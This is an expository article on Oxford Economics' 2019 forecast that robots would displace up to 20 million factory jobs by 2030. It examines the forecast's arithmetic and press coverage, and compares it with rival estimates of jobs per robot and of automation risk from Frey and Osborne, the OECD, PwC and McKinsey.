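# Oxford Economics' forecast of 20 million factory jobs lost to robots: reception, rival estimates and later data

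## What Oxford Economics forecast in 2019 and how it reached the figure

Oxford Economics, a British consultancy that builds economic models and forecasts markets for its clients, released *How Robots Change the World*, a study of how industrial robots affect factory employment, on June 26, 2019. Its main estimate is that robots will displace up to 20 million manufacturing jobs worldwide by 2030. A condensed version appeared under the same title that year in the journal *Economic Outlook*. Three of the firm's staff, Edward Cone, Richard Holt and Michael Zielenziger, won a Society of Professional Economists prize for an essay on the regional results.

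The number of industrial robots in use had tripled in two decades, and factories in China were taking about one in three new ones. *Automation and inequality* (Dent-Spargo, 2019) reports that Oxford Economics wanted to give policymakers an early warning system because it expected the losses to fall unevenly between and within countries.

In the forecast, an industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine, usually an arm, that does physical production work. The study also discusses robots in warehouses, shops and hospitals, but the job forecast excludes them, along with software. *AI and robots in 2025* (Lambert, 2024), a retrospective by one of the firm's directors, describes the study's quantitative analysis as focused on hardware and industrial uses.

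A displaced job is one that would have existed without the robots, so a factory that buys robots and then doesn't replace its retiring welders has displaced jobs without laying anyone off. According to the study, as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Robots could displace 20 million manufacturing jobs by 2030*, manufacturing employment in 2030 would be 8.5% smaller than "if robots were not remaking the market." Twenty million is 8.5% of about 235 million, which is therefore the number of people who would work in manufacturing in 2030 without the robots' effect. Factory employment could rise between 2019 and 2030 and the forecast could still be right. The 20 million is also a gross figure, which doesn't subtract the jobs that the same technology creates. The firm was much less gloomy about the net effect on employment.

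### From robot counts to jobs per robot

The robot counts come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. Business Insider India's *Robots are on their way to taking 20 million manufacturing jobs* (2019) described them as surveys of robot suppliers in 50 countries from 1994 to 2014. It said Oxford Economics focused on the places that together had more than 90% of installations, including the European Union, the United States, Japan, South Korea and China. Some of the data must be later than 2014, because the firm's count of past job losses in China, as reported by Supply Chain Dive, runs to 2016.

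The economists used these counts and employment records to infer a jobs-per-robot estimate, the average number of jobs that one additional robot displaces. It is a statistical result about whole economies and regions, not based on observing particular factories. Dent-Spargo, who gives the fullest outline, reports that each new industrial robot since 2004 had displaced 1.6 manufacturing workers on average. The effect was 1.3 workers in the first year and grew as companies learned to get more out of the machines.

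The estimate varied with local income. Logistics Manager's *Robot rate of adoption accelerates* reported 2.2 jobs lost per additional robot in lower-income regions and 1.3 in higher-income ones. (This 1.3 is unrelated to the first-year figure.) The firm attributed the difference to workers' skills. Dent-Spargo cites its British data, in which machine operatives and workers in elementary jobs, whose work robots do most easily, made up about 33% of the manufacturing workforce in lower-income regions and 22% in higher-income ones.

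It is less clear how well the 1.6 figure applies where the firm expected most of the robots to go. The abstract of the Society of Professional Economists' *2019/20 Rybczynski Prize Essay* describes the modeling as covering "a range of advanced economies." If the figure comes mainly from those economies, applying it to China assumes it holds there too, and the firm's regional result suggests it could be higher in poorer places.

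The firm estimated that robots had displaced 1.7 million manufacturing jobs since 2000. Prolific London lists the largest losses as about 550,000 jobs in China, 400,000 in Europe and 260,000 in the United States. RealClearPolicy's *Automation, Jobs and Productivity* (2019) puts the American loss at 2% of the manufacturing workforce and the Chinese loss at 1%.

The figure of 1.6 jobs lost per robot most likely refers to each robot added to the stock, the number of robots in use at a given date, rather than to each installation. Prolific London, following the firm's announcement closely, gives the figure per "new robot installation," while the regional figures are per additional robot. A factory that replaces a worn-out robot makes an installation but adds nothing to the stock. Dent-Spargo reports that the United States and Europe together had added 370,000 robots to their stock since 2000.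 At 1.6 jobs each, that makes 592,000 jobs, reasonably close to the 660,000 that the firm attributed to the two. Counting installations would give far too many job losses. The International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) records about 152,000 installations in Europe and 112,000 in the Americas (a somewhat wider area than the United States) from 2014 to 2016. At the same rate, those three years alone would account for some 420,000 of the 660,000 jobs.

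### The projection to 2030

The firm expected the world's robot stock to grow from 2.25 million to as many as 20 million by 2030, with 14 million of them in China. It gave three reasons. First, robots were getting cheaper relative to people. Supply Chain Digest's *Oxford Economics Says Robots Benefits will Outweigh Cons* (2019) cites an 11% fall in the average unit price between 2011 and 2016, and Chinese labor costs had meanwhile risen. Second, robots were becoming more capable and quicker to install. Third, demand for manufactured goods was growing, above all in China, which had only 68 robots per 10,000 workers in general manufacturing, compared with 303 in Japan and 631 in South Korea.

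The forecast implies that growth in the number of robots will accelerate steeply. The stock had tripled over two decades, a little under 6% a year, and doubled since 2010, perhaps 9% a year. Going from 2.25 million to 20 million in eleven years would take about 22% a year. The firm did have evidence of a recent surge. Taylor reports in *Robotization will add $5T to the world economy by 2030* that companies had installed as many robots in the previous four years as in the eight before that. Even so, the forecast of 14 million robots in China is startling. China had about a fifth of the world's stock in 2019, or roughly 450,000 robots. With 14 million and an unchanged workforce, its density would rise from 68 per 10,000 workers to about 2,100, more than three times South Korea's.

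Oxford Economics forecast that robots would displace up to 20 million factory jobs by 2030. Supply Chain Digest calls these "additional" jobs, which would put them on top of the 1.7 million already displaced. Dent-Spargo gives the figure as "almost 20 million" at the current level of investment. The Recycler's *China robots* (2019) puts the losses at more than 11 million in China, just under 2 million in the European Union, just under 1.7 million in the United States, just under 800,000 in South Korea and 3 million in all other countries. With China at exactly 11 million, these add up to 18.5 million. AIwire's *Robots Take Aim at Low Wage Workers, 20M Job Losses by 2030* (2019) puts China's losses at approximately 12 million, which raises the sum to 19.5 million and fits "almost 20 million" well.

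### Jobs created, growth and the vulnerable regions

Oxford Economics said that robots create jobs "at a rate comparable to the pace of job destruction," which would leave the net effect on global employment near zero. According to Supply Chain Digest, robots make goods cheaper to produce, so prices fall, households can buy more with the same income, and the extra spending supports jobs across the economy. Most of those jobs are outside manufacturing. In a passage that The Recycler reproduces, the firm thought it unlikely that new factory jobs would match the number displaced.

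Oxford Economics gave a number, a date and a split by country for the job losses, while Prolific London's summary mentions only "millions" of new jobs. Adrian Cooper, the chief executive, wrote in his introductory note that "tens of millions of existing jobs will be lost," which is at or above the top of the firm's estimate. *Don't fear the robots but do prepare for them*, a follow-up the firm published after the pandemic began, was more optimistic and predicted that robots would ultimately create more jobs than they destroy.

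The firm also worried about where displaced workers would go. Its economists tracked the job moves of more than 35,000 people in the United States and found that over half of those who left production work in the previous two decades went into transport, construction and maintenance, or office and administrative work. The firm judged these occupations to be among the most vulnerable to automation over the following decade.

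To estimate the effect on growth, the economists used the firm's Global Economic Model, a simulation of the world economy. They had estimated that a 1% rise in robots per manufacturing worker increases output per worker across the whole workforce by 0.1%. They then modelled a scenario in which robot installations were 30% above the baseline forecast by 2030. World GDP in that year came out 5.3% higher, a gain of $4.9 trillion, which the firm called the "robotics dividend." At the 0.1% ratio, even a 30% larger stock of robots would directly raise output per worker by only about 3%, so the rest of the gain has to come from other effects in the model.

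To show where the losses would hurt most, the firm built a Robot Vulnerability Index for the regions of seven countries: the United States, Germany, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Vision Systems Design's *Oxford Economics study on robotics and industrial automation* (2019) lists the index's components as a region's dependence on manufacturing jobs, its current use of robots and the productivity of its factory workers. Regions with less productive workers and few robots score as more vulnerable because more of their automation is still to come. Oregon and Louisiana scored highest among American states, at 0.58 each, with Texas at 0.50, according to InnovationMap. In Britain, Cumbria was among the most exposed regions and London among the least. The index doesn't predict how many jobs each region will lose, and it leaves out China, which accounts for more than half of the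 forecast losses.

### Do the robot and job totals belong together?

Most summaries of the study give three numbers that are inconsistent: 20 million robots, 1.6 jobs displaced per robot and 20 million jobs lost. Growth from 2.25 million robots to 20 million would add 17.75 million, which would displace 28.4 million jobs at 1.6 jobs each. Using the first-year effect of 1.3 still gives 23 million. Counting installations instead of additions to the stock widens the gap, because replacement robots would then displace jobs too. At 1.6 jobs each, displacing 20 million jobs would take only 12.5 million extra robots, or a stock of 14.75 million in 2030.

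A possible explanation comes from two less-quoted figures. RealClearPolicy reports that as many as 30 million manufacturing jobs could disappear by 2030 under a "high-investment scenario" with heavier robot purchases. Asian Robotics Review's *Three Trends in Global Robotics* reprints long passages of the study, including one that puts China's robot total at close to 8 million in 2030, although Cooper's note on the same page gives 14 million. The table multiplies each robot total by 1.6 and lists the result beside the nearest published job figure.

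| Robots in use in 2030 | Added to the 2019 stock | Jobs displaced at 1.6 each | Nearest published job figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 20 million | 17.75 million | 28.4 million | Up to 30 million, high-investment scenario (RealClearPolicy) |
| World, 14.75 million (worked backward) | 12.5 million | 20 million | Up to 20 million (Oxford Economics) |
| China, 14 million | 13.55 million | 21.7 million | Close to 14 million (RealClearPolicy) |
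| China, 8 million | 7.55 million | 12.1 million | About 12 million (AIwire) |

The figures for China match very closely at 8 million robots. At 14 million, China alone would lose more jobs than the forecast total for the whole world. The simplest reading is that the 20 million lost jobs come from a baseline scenario with 14 or 15 million robots worldwide. The 20 million robots, 14 million of them in China, would then come from the high-investment scenario, where job losses are nearer 30 million. RealClearPolicy's figure of close to 14 million displaced Chinese workers fits neither scenario and may be the number of robots mistakenly reported as the number of jobs.

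The study's wording conflicts with this reading. Supply Chain Digest quotes a sentence in which China reaches 14 million robots "if this trajectory of investment continues." The passage with 8 million carries almost the same condition, that investment keeps growing at its current trajectory. Both sentences seem to describe the baseline, but at most one of them can. The firm may have attached the wrong scenario to one of them, or revised the number between versions of the text. Asian Robotics Review's page dates from after the start of the pandemic and mixes the 2019 passages with later material. Lambert's 2024 retrospective repeats the 20 million jobs without naming a scenario or a robot total. The mismatch remains unexplained, and it affects any later test of the forecast. If the world had 15 million robots in 2030, that would be well short of the headline robot total but, at 1.6 jobs per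 robot, enough to produce the headline job loss.

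## Press coverage and criticism of the figures

News outlets covered the study widely in the week after its release. Most gave only the 20 million figure for job losses and left out the high-investment scenario. They varied in whether they included the words "up to", the restriction to manufacturing, and the firm's view that robots would also create jobs.

### How the news reports differed

BBC News' *Robots 'to replace up to 20 million factory jobs' by 2030* (2019) was the most careful coverage. Its headline kept both limits, and the third sentence of the story added that automation would boost jobs and growth. An analysis further down called the study "more nuanced" than earlier predictions because it predicted that robots would create as many jobs as they destroyed, a point repeated in the last line. The headline, however, mentioned only the losses, and Wolters (2020) quotes it as one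 of the period's "gloomy headlines" in *Robots, Automation, and Employment*, a survey of research written at MIT.

ABC News changed Oxford Economics' "up to 20 million" to "about 20 million" in Good Morning America's *Robots could replace 20 million manufacturing jobs worldwide by 2030*, but included the firm's opinion that fears of global job destruction appear exaggerated. Fox Business' *Robots could take 20M manufacturing jobs by 2030, report claims* quoted the firm's chief executive on new jobs in "yet-to-exist industries." Business Insider India wrote that robots "will displace" 20 million jobs and didn't mention any new ones.

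| Outlet | "Up to" in the headline | "Manufacturing" or "factory" in the headline | Jobs created, in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC News | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Good Morning America | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fox Business | No | Yes | Yes, in a quotation |
| Business Insider India | No | Yes | No |
| South China Morning Post | No | Yes | No, only a boost to the economy |

The South China Morning Post, which ran a Bloomberg story, kept the comparison with a world without robots. Prolific London left it out and wrote that the manufacturing workforce "will be 8.5% smaller by 2030". That reads like a fall from the 2019 level, which Oxford Economics hadn't forecast.

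Some outlets made larger mistakes. Oman Observer's *Robots to take 20m jobs by 2030* (2019) left "manufacturing" out of the headline but included it in the first sentence. The trade site IPE Search wrote in *Robots could take 20 million jobs by 2030* (2019) that robots could displace about 8.5% of "the global workforce," which would be over 250 million jobs, since the world has more than 3 billion workers. Both the BBC and ABC reported that a 30% rise in robot installations would add $5 trillion to world GDP. The 30% is relative to Oxford Economics' baseline forecast, which already assumed several times as many robots as in 2019.

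Business Insider India's article on the forecast also cited McKinsey's figure of 800 million people out of work by 2030, as if the two were comparable. It did note that Oxford Economics covered only manufacturing, but McKinsey's figure is the top of a very wide range and covers all kinds of work and automation. The article also gave two incompatible counts of past American job losses. It cited Oxford Economics' figure of 260,000 since the turn of the century and then, in a sentence with a missing verb, seemed to blame robots for the loss of 5 million factory jobs since 2000. Five million is roughly the entire fall in American factory employment, which had other causes too, such as competition from imports.

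John Naughton's 2019 Observer column, *The robots are definitely coming*, doesn't mention the 20 million or any other job total, and it leaves out the firm's view that robots would create as many jobs as they destroyed. Naughton writes about inequality and quotes the finding that robots displace more jobs in a country's poorer regions. This was arguably a better choice than the headline number, because the regional result comes from past data and doesn't depend on a forecast of robot sales. But he presents the study as being about "Automation 2.0", by which he means machine learning taking over routine white-collar work, and the job forecast excludes software. He also writes of lower-income regions "of the world", although the firm compared regions within the same country.

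The emphasis on losses came partly from Oxford Economics. Prolific London's version of the firm's announcement opens with the 20 million lost jobs and mentions the new ones later. On the web page for *How robots change the world*, the firm wrote that up to 20 million jobs "are set to be lost", which presents a maximum as a certainty. Its 2024 review dropped "up to". James Lambert, one of the firm's directors, was calmer on BBC Radio in 2019. AIwire quotes him as saying, "We're not predicting the fall of society," and he thought there was time to adjust.

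### Reception among economists and industry

The firm's essay on the regional results won the Society of Professional Economists' Rybczynski Prize for 2019/20, which KPMG sponsors. The prize suggests other economists thought well of the regional work, but it doesn't mean anyone had checked the 20 million figure.

Brent Orrell, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, accepted the projections in an article for RealClearPolicy. He repeated the firm's advice against protecting jobs from automation and its call for lifelong learning. He also proposed turning the "haphazard collection" of federal retraining programs into a flexible system in which workers direct their own training, with better and faster information about the labor market. He expected job losses in poorer industrial areas to feed populism. Orrell called the projections "eye-popping" but doesn't seem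 to have looked at them closely. He wrote that China would have nearly 14 million of the world's 20 million robots in 2030 and called this 20% of the total, when it is about 70%.

Few economists or industry bodies seem to have criticized the study by name. Vision Systems Design doubted that the new jobs would equal the 20 million lost, but Oxford Economics had said much the same about factory jobs. In the same article, Earl Yardley of Industrial Vision Systems, a supplier of machine-vision equipment, was more positive. He said that automation saves companies large sums on product recalls and that they can use the money to expand and hire, but he did not estimate how many people they would hire.

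Silicon UK's *Robots To Replace 20 Million Factory Jobs* reported that the study contradicted a World Bank finding from earlier in 2019 that automation had so far had little effect on jobs worldwide. The contradiction is doubtful, because the 1.7 million jobs that Oxford Economics counted as lost since 2000 are less than 1% of the world's factory jobs, which is close to negligible. Information Age's *Andrew Yang, technofear and why we can't wait years and years* made a similar comparison and judged the losses "not massive" relative to the workforce.

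Other robot forecasts drew harsher criticism. In CEPR's *The Robots Taking the Jobs Industry* (2019), published four months before the Oxford Economics study, the economist Dean Baker argued that mass replacement of workers would show up as very fast growth in output per worker. American productivity growth had instead dropped from almost 3% a year between 1995 and 2005 to less than 1.3% since 2006. This does not count against Oxford Economics, whose forecast is smaller than it sounds. Making the same goods with 8.5% fewer workers raises output per worker by about 9% over eleven years, or 0.8% a year, and only in manufacturing.

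The International Federation of Robotics, the trade body that supplied the robot counts, has also criticized job forecasts in general. *The Impact of Robots* (2026) lists several common faults without naming any forecaster. One is assuming that companies will automate whatever is technically possible. This criticism doesn't apply to Oxford Economics' projection, which was based on robot purchases. Another is stressing the jobs destroyed and neglecting those created. Oxford Economics discussed both but gave a worldwide figure only for the losses.

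### Other estimates of jobs per robot

The figure of 1.6 jobs lost per robot is easier to test than the 20 million, because other economists have used the federation's data to estimate similar effects. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared US commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. The federation doesn't count robots by zone, so they estimated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries, weighting the growth of robot use in each industry by that industry's share of local jobs before the robots arrived. A car-making area therefore has high exposure. To exclude changes specific to American companies, they used data on how quickly the same industries had adopted robots in Europe.

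Employment in the more exposed zones fell by about six jobs for each additional robot, relative to the other zones. This includes jobs outside the factories, such as those in shops and construction, which are lost when local people have less to spend. The national estimate is lower, at 3.3 jobs per robot, because robots also make goods cheaper for people in other zones and raise income from capital.

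A comparison between zones can't measure benefits that reach all of them, so Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated these with a model. Mishel and Bivens (2017), of the Economic Policy Institute, found the national result in the paper's first version unconvincing because they thought its assumptions were unrealistic. The local result is better supported and changed little between versions, from 5.6 jobs lost per robot in *Robots and Jobs* (2017) to about six in 2020.

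The estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot is a bigger problem for the optimistic part of the Oxford Economics study than for its job-loss forecast. It already allows for the jobs that cheaper goods support, so if it is right, robots in the United States destroyed jobs faster than they created them, at least up to 2007.

The International Federation of Robotics called the research "wrong" in May 2020, after MIT News had publicized it in *How many jobs do robots really replace?*, according to Crowe's *Robots vs. jobs* (2020). The federation pointed to American carmaking, the industry with the most robots, where employment rose by 22% between 2013 and 2018, from 824,400 to 1,005,000. The world's robot stock grew by about 65% over the same years.

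Rising employment in carmaking doesn't show what would have happened without robots. Car sales were recovering from the financial crisis, and with fewer robots, carmakers might have hired more people, or lost business to foreign competitors and hired fewer. The federation also compared a worldwide robot count with American jobs, in years that Acemoglu and Restrepo hadn't studied. The two economists had already checked that the car industry alone wasn't responsible for their result. The federation's better point is that data ending in 2007 may be a poor guide to the effects of later robots, but we can't tell from its figures whether that is true.

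Graetz and Michaels (2015), in *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*, reached a different result by comparing 14 industries in 17 developed countries from 1993 to 2007. Because productive industries might buy more robots, they also used a measure of how replaceable each industry's workers were, based on the tasks Americans did in 1980, before robots were common. They found that robots raised productivity and wages and had no significant effect on total hours worked. They also found some evidence that robots reduced hours for low-skilled workers and, to a lesser extent, for middle-skilled ones.

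Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the American method to German local labor markets between 1994 and 2014. Robots reduced factory employment, but new service jobs fully offset the losses, so the losses don't show up in total employment. Existing factory workers tended to stay with their employers and move to new tasks, while young people found fewer openings in manufacturing and started out in services instead. Those who had to leave their plants lost significant earnings. An earlier version of this research, which Wolters summarizes, put the factory losses at two jobs per robot, or 23% of the decline in German manufacturing employment over the period.

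The International Federation of Robotics, which represents the robot industry, describes the employment effects in Japan as generally positive or neutral and attributes this to strong industrial demand and a shortage of workers. It gives no estimate of jobs gained or lost per robot. Dauth and colleagues say that Japanese robot counts are hard to compare with those of other countries because of a major change in which machines count as robots.

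| Estimate | Place and period | Jobs counted | Effect of robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Economics | Advanced economies, since 2004 | Manufacturing | 1.6 fewer per robot |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo, local | United States, 1990–2007 | All jobs in a commuting zone | About 6 fewer per robot |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo, national | United States, 1990–2007 | All jobs, after gains elsewhere | 3.3 fewer per robot |
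| Early German estimate, from Wolters | Germany, 1994–2014 | Manufacturing | 2 fewer per robot |
| Dauth and colleagues | Germany, 1994–2014 | All jobs | No net loss |
| Graetz and Michaels | 17 countries, 1993–2007 | Hours worked in 14 industries | No significant change |

The closest match to Oxford Economics' figure of 1.6 factory jobs lost per robot is the German estimate of two, which also counts only factory jobs. This makes 1.6 plausible as a past average for rich countries. The American estimates are higher partly because they include jobs in retail and construction. But even among factory jobs, Dauth and colleagues found German losses about half as large as the American ones using the same method. The German losses were concentrated in places with weaker unions, which suggests that labor institutions also affect how many jobs are lost to robots.

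Studies of individual companies often find that robots increase employment. Wolters describes a study of 1,900 Spanish manufacturers between 1990 and 2016, in which companies that adopted robots increased their workforces by an average of 10% while their competitors shrank. When robot users' share of an industry's sales rose from zero to half, the companies without robots lost 10% of their jobs. A French study of 2010 to 2015 also found that companies buying robots grew, while employment in their industries as a whole fell. A company-level study can therefore find a job gain where an industry-level study of the same robots finds a loss.

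The same thing can happen between countries. Wolters also cites French research, using a broader measure of automation, that found significant employment gains only in industries facing international competition. Some of those gains probably came from taking customers from foreign companies. The world as a whole can't gain jobs this way, so national results like this one are a weak basis for optimism about a global total.

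### Applying the average to millions more robots

If each additional robot displaces an average of 1.6 jobs, the forecast loss of 20 million factory jobs would require 12.5 million more robots, over eight times as many as the world added in the previous two decades.

There are reasons to expect future robots to displace fewer workers each. Companies presumably automate the most suitable work first, and as robots get cheaper, it becomes worth buying them for jobs where they save less labor. Graetz and Michaels found some evidence of diminishing returns to robot use. Aging also matters because it can leave factories short of workers, and a robot bought because a factory can't find a welder may not displace anyone. The International Federation of Robotics names labor shortages as a main reason for buying robots, though an industry body has an interest in that explanation.

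The effect could also be larger. Robots are becoming more capable, and Oxford Economics found that the effect grew after the first year. If 12.5 million additional robots each replaced one job on average, 12.5 million jobs would be lost. At the German figure of two jobs per robot, the loss would be 25 million. None of the estimates in the table is specific to China, where the firm expected more than half of the losses.

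## Rival estimates based on what machines could do

Oxford Economics based its forecast on the robots that companies were likely to buy. Most of the other well-known estimates of the 2010s were based on how much of people's work machines could do, whether or not anyone would pay for them. These estimates usually give the share of jobs at high risk, meaning jobs that researchers judge technically automatable with a probability of about 70% or more. For the United States alone, the published figures run from 9% to 47%. Most of that gap comes from differences in statistical methods, because the highest and lowest figures rest on the same expert judgments about technology.

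### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The judgments come from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. They used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked 70 occupations they felt confident about and labelled each one 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it couldn't.

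To cover the other 632 occupations, they identified three "engineering bottlenecks" that still limited what machines could do: perceiving and handling objects in messy surroundings, creativity, and social intelligence. They used nine O\*NET measures, including finger dexterity, originality and negotiation, as proxies for these bottlenecks. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, then used the measures to estimate the probability that each occupation could be automated.

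Occupations that scored above 0.7 employed 47% of American workers in 2010, or about 65 million people. Another 19% were at medium risk and 33% at low risk. The high-risk group included most workers in transport and logistics, most office support staff and most factory production workers, as well as cashiers and telemarketers.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier a hundred times by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the rest. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. This is good evidence that the labels follow a consistent pattern, but not that they are correct, because the test only compares the classifier's predictions with the researchers' own labels.

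Frey and Osborne gave no firm date for their estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, only "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two." They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." The estimate is therefore based on the technology of 2013 and the mix of jobs in 2010. It doesn't count new jobs, and it is compatible with full employment.

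### How 47% became 9%

Frey and Osborne's estimate is occupation-based, meaning that everyone in an occupation gets the same score. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected that people in the same occupation do different tasks. They made a task-based estimate, which scores individual workers. The three were economists at ZEW, a research institute in Mannheim, and the OECD states that its working papers don't represent its official views, though people often call the result the OECD's figure.

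They used Frey and Osborne's scores without reassessing any technology, and matched them to American workers in PIAAC, an OECD survey that asks adults what they do in their jobs. The survey gave only broad occupational groups, so each worker matched several scores. The researchers gradually gave more weight to the scores that best fitted each worker's answers. They then used a regression to estimate how the scores vary with tasks and other characteristics, and to calculate a new score for each worker surveyed in the United States and 20 other countries.

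In the United States, 9% of workers had jobs with an estimated automatability of 70% or more. The average across all 21 countries was also 9%, and national shares ranged from 6% in South Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria. An earlier occupation-based study had put Germany's share at 59%. *Digitisation Challenges Far Fewer Jobs in the OECD Than Expected*, a ZEW press release, gives the timeframe as the next two decades.

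Bookkeeping clerks illustrate how the fall comes about. Frey and Osborne gave the occupation a score of 98%, so all of its workers count as being at high risk. But Arntz and colleagues cite survey data in which only 24% of these clerks work without group work or face-to-face contact, both of which are hard to automate. If those 24% keep their score of 98% and the rest drop to 65%, the share at high risk falls from 100% to 24%. The 65% is invented for illustration, and in the actual model, contact with other people is one of many things that affect a score. Among retail salespeople, who scored 92%, only 4% work without either kind of contact, so the same exercise would reduce the share from 100% to 4%.

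The national figure would fall from 47% to 9% if only about one in five workers in the high-risk occupations stayed above the threshold and nobody from other occupations rose above it.

The cutoff exaggerates the change. In the bookkeeping example, the clerks' average score falls from 98% to about 73%, while the number at high risk falls by three-quarters. A clerk who scores 65% is still more likely than not to have an automatable job but no longer counts as high risk. Across the whole economy, the average may barely change, because the task-based method also raises some of the very low scores. So the 9% doesn't mean that Arntz and her coauthors thought machines could do only a fifth as much as Frey and Osborne thought they could.

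They also did not treat the 9% as a forecast of job losses. They argued that companies adopt technology slowly, that workers can switch to other tasks, and that new technology also creates jobs. *Automation, skills use and training*, a 2018 OECD working paper by Nedelkoska and Quintini, used finer occupational categories. It estimated that 14% of jobs were at high risk of automation and that another 32% had a 50% to 70% probability of being automated.

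### Frey and Osborne's reply

In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) accepted that their method missed differences within occupations but thought these were small. They wrote that a taxi driver or cashier does much the same job everywhere, and they found it hard to believe that such differences could explain the gap between 14% and 47%. They also expected companies to simplify work so that machines could do it. Farm laborers' tasks in 1900 varied somewhat with soil and weather, yet nearly all of those in rich countries ended up with tractors.

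Taxi drivers and cashiers are convenient examples, but the bookkeeping figures suggest that work varies a good deal in at least some occupations. The tractor argument is stronger because it applies even where tasks vary. An employer could give all the client meetings to a few clerks and automate the rest of the work.

Osborne and Frey's most damaging criticism is that the 9% estimate is based on workers' sex, education and income as well as their tasks. They pointed out that, by this method, a female taxi driver with a PhD is less likely to lose her job to a self-driving car than a man who has driven for decades. Low pay and little schooling are common in automatable jobs, but they don't make a job automatable. The 2018 OECD paper left out demographic variables, which Osborne and Frey thought might explain its higher figure of 14%. They also noted that the median job in that paper had a 48%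 chance of being automatable, which makes the 14% look less reassuring.

Finally, they argued that the best model is the one that most accurately predicts the experts' labels, and that theirs did better than the OECD paper's simpler one. This is a reasonable test of a classifier, but the labels describe whole occupations, so it can't show how much individual jobs differ within the same occupation.

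### PwC's attempts at a middle figure

The accounting and consulting firm PwC investigated why the two estimates differed so much. Its report *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017) first reproduced the 9% result from the same survey, then reran the model with different sets of predictors. The better the model predicted Frey and Osborne's scores, the more jobs came out at high risk. PwC concluded that the 9% was largely an artifact of a model that pushed most jobs' risk scores toward the middle of the range. It kept the weighting procedure for matching workers to occupations but built a separate, more accurate algorithm to score the jobs. The new method put 38% of American jobs at high risk by the early 2030s, along with 35% in Germany, 30% in Britain and 21% in Japan.

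PwC was right that a weak model bunches scores in the middle and so leaves few above 70%. But its remedy, predicting Frey and Osborne's scores more closely, can't show that those scores were right for individual workers. A model that predicted them perfectly would simply reproduce them and give a figure close to 47%. PwC's algorithm also uses workers' education, so the objection about the taxi driver with a PhD applies to it too.

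In February 2018 the firm extended the method to more than 200,000 workers in 29 countries. PwC's *Will robots really steal our jobs?* divides automation into three overlapping waves:

| Wave | Main kinds of work | Jobs at high risk, cumulative average |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, to the early 2020s | Simple calculation and analysis of structured data, especially in finance | About 3% |
| Augmentation, to the late 2020s | Clerical tasks, and robots in controlled settings such as warehouses | About 20% |
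| Autonomy, to the mid-2030s | Physical labor, manual dexterity and driving | About 30% |

PwC's final estimate of the share of jobs at risk ranged from 22% in Finland and South Korea to 44% in Slovakia. After adjusting for each country's mix of industries, PwC found that countries with more industrial robots per factory worker tended to have fewer jobs at risk. It suggested that their workforces had already partly adapted. Oxford Economics reasoned similarly when it rated regions with few robots as more vulnerable. However, countries with many robots also tend to have well-educated workers, which lowers their risk scores in PwC's model regardless of whether they have adapted.

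PwC's *What will be the net impact of AI and related technologies* (July 2018) estimated how many jobs Britain would lose and gain between 2017 and 2037. It started with the 30% of British jobs at high risk and cut this by a third, to 20%, or 7.0 million jobs, to allow for economic, legal and organizational obstacles. PwC also estimated that AI and related technologies would add about 0.9% a year to output, or roughly 20% over the two decades, and assumed that employment would rise by the same percentage. This gave 7.2 million new jobs and a net gain of 169,000.

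The near-perfect balance is sensitive to the one-third reduction, which was a judgment. If obstacles stopped only a fifth of the automation, displacement would rise to 8.4 million, for a net loss of about 1.2 million jobs. PwC modelled optimistic and pessimistic scenarios for this reason. It also pointed out that Oxford Economics, in a 2017 report on AI with the technology company Cisco, had simply assumed that new jobs would exactly offset the displaced ones. That report was separate from the robot forecast, but it is a reason for caution about the firm's similar claim for robots in 2019.

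For manufacturing alone, PwC's estimate was bleak: 814,000 British jobs displaced and only 133,000 created, a net loss of 25%.

### McKinsey's 400 million and 800 million

In its 2017 report *Jobs lost, jobs gained*, the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, divided some 800 occupations into more than 2,000 activities and assessed whether existing technology could do each one. It found that about half of all paid working time was technically automatable, though very few occupations were automatable in full.

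McKinsey then modelled how quickly employers would adopt the technology, which Frey and Osborne had avoided doing. The speed depended on how long it takes to develop working products, what they cost compared with wages, and how readily regulators and the public accept them. In the slowest scenario, automation would displace almost nobody by 2030. At the midpoint it would take over about 15% of the world's work, equal to 400 million full-time workers, and in the fastest scenario about 30%, equal to 800 million.

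McKinsey's figure of 800 million is the maximum, twice the midpoint. It is a count of automated hours converted into full-time workers, not a forecast of unemployment. If machines took over a quarter of each of four people's work, that would count as one displaced worker even if all four kept their jobs. McKinsey estimated that between 75 million and 375 million people might have to change occupational category, and thought that enough new work could appear to replace what was lost, given sufficient growth and investment.

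McKinsey's newer work gives more attention to these moves between occupations. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, September 2026) estimates that about 11 million American workers, or 7% of employees, may need to find a new occupation over the next decade. The range is 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how this affects demand for labor. In the base estimate, automation reduces demand for labor by the equivalent of 36 million jobs, while economic growth and the AI industry add more than 40 million.

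The 11 million is much smaller than the 36 million because much of the change happens within occupations. Ramírez and colleagues expect the declining jobs to be mainly in office support, sales and transport. They also expect about 85% of the growing jobs to require a credential or certification, so many people could still be unable to get a job even if there were a surplus. Like the 2017 figures, these are model results that depend on chosen assumptions. They can't be used to update the 800 million, which was for the whole world.

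### Why 20 million and 800 million can both be right

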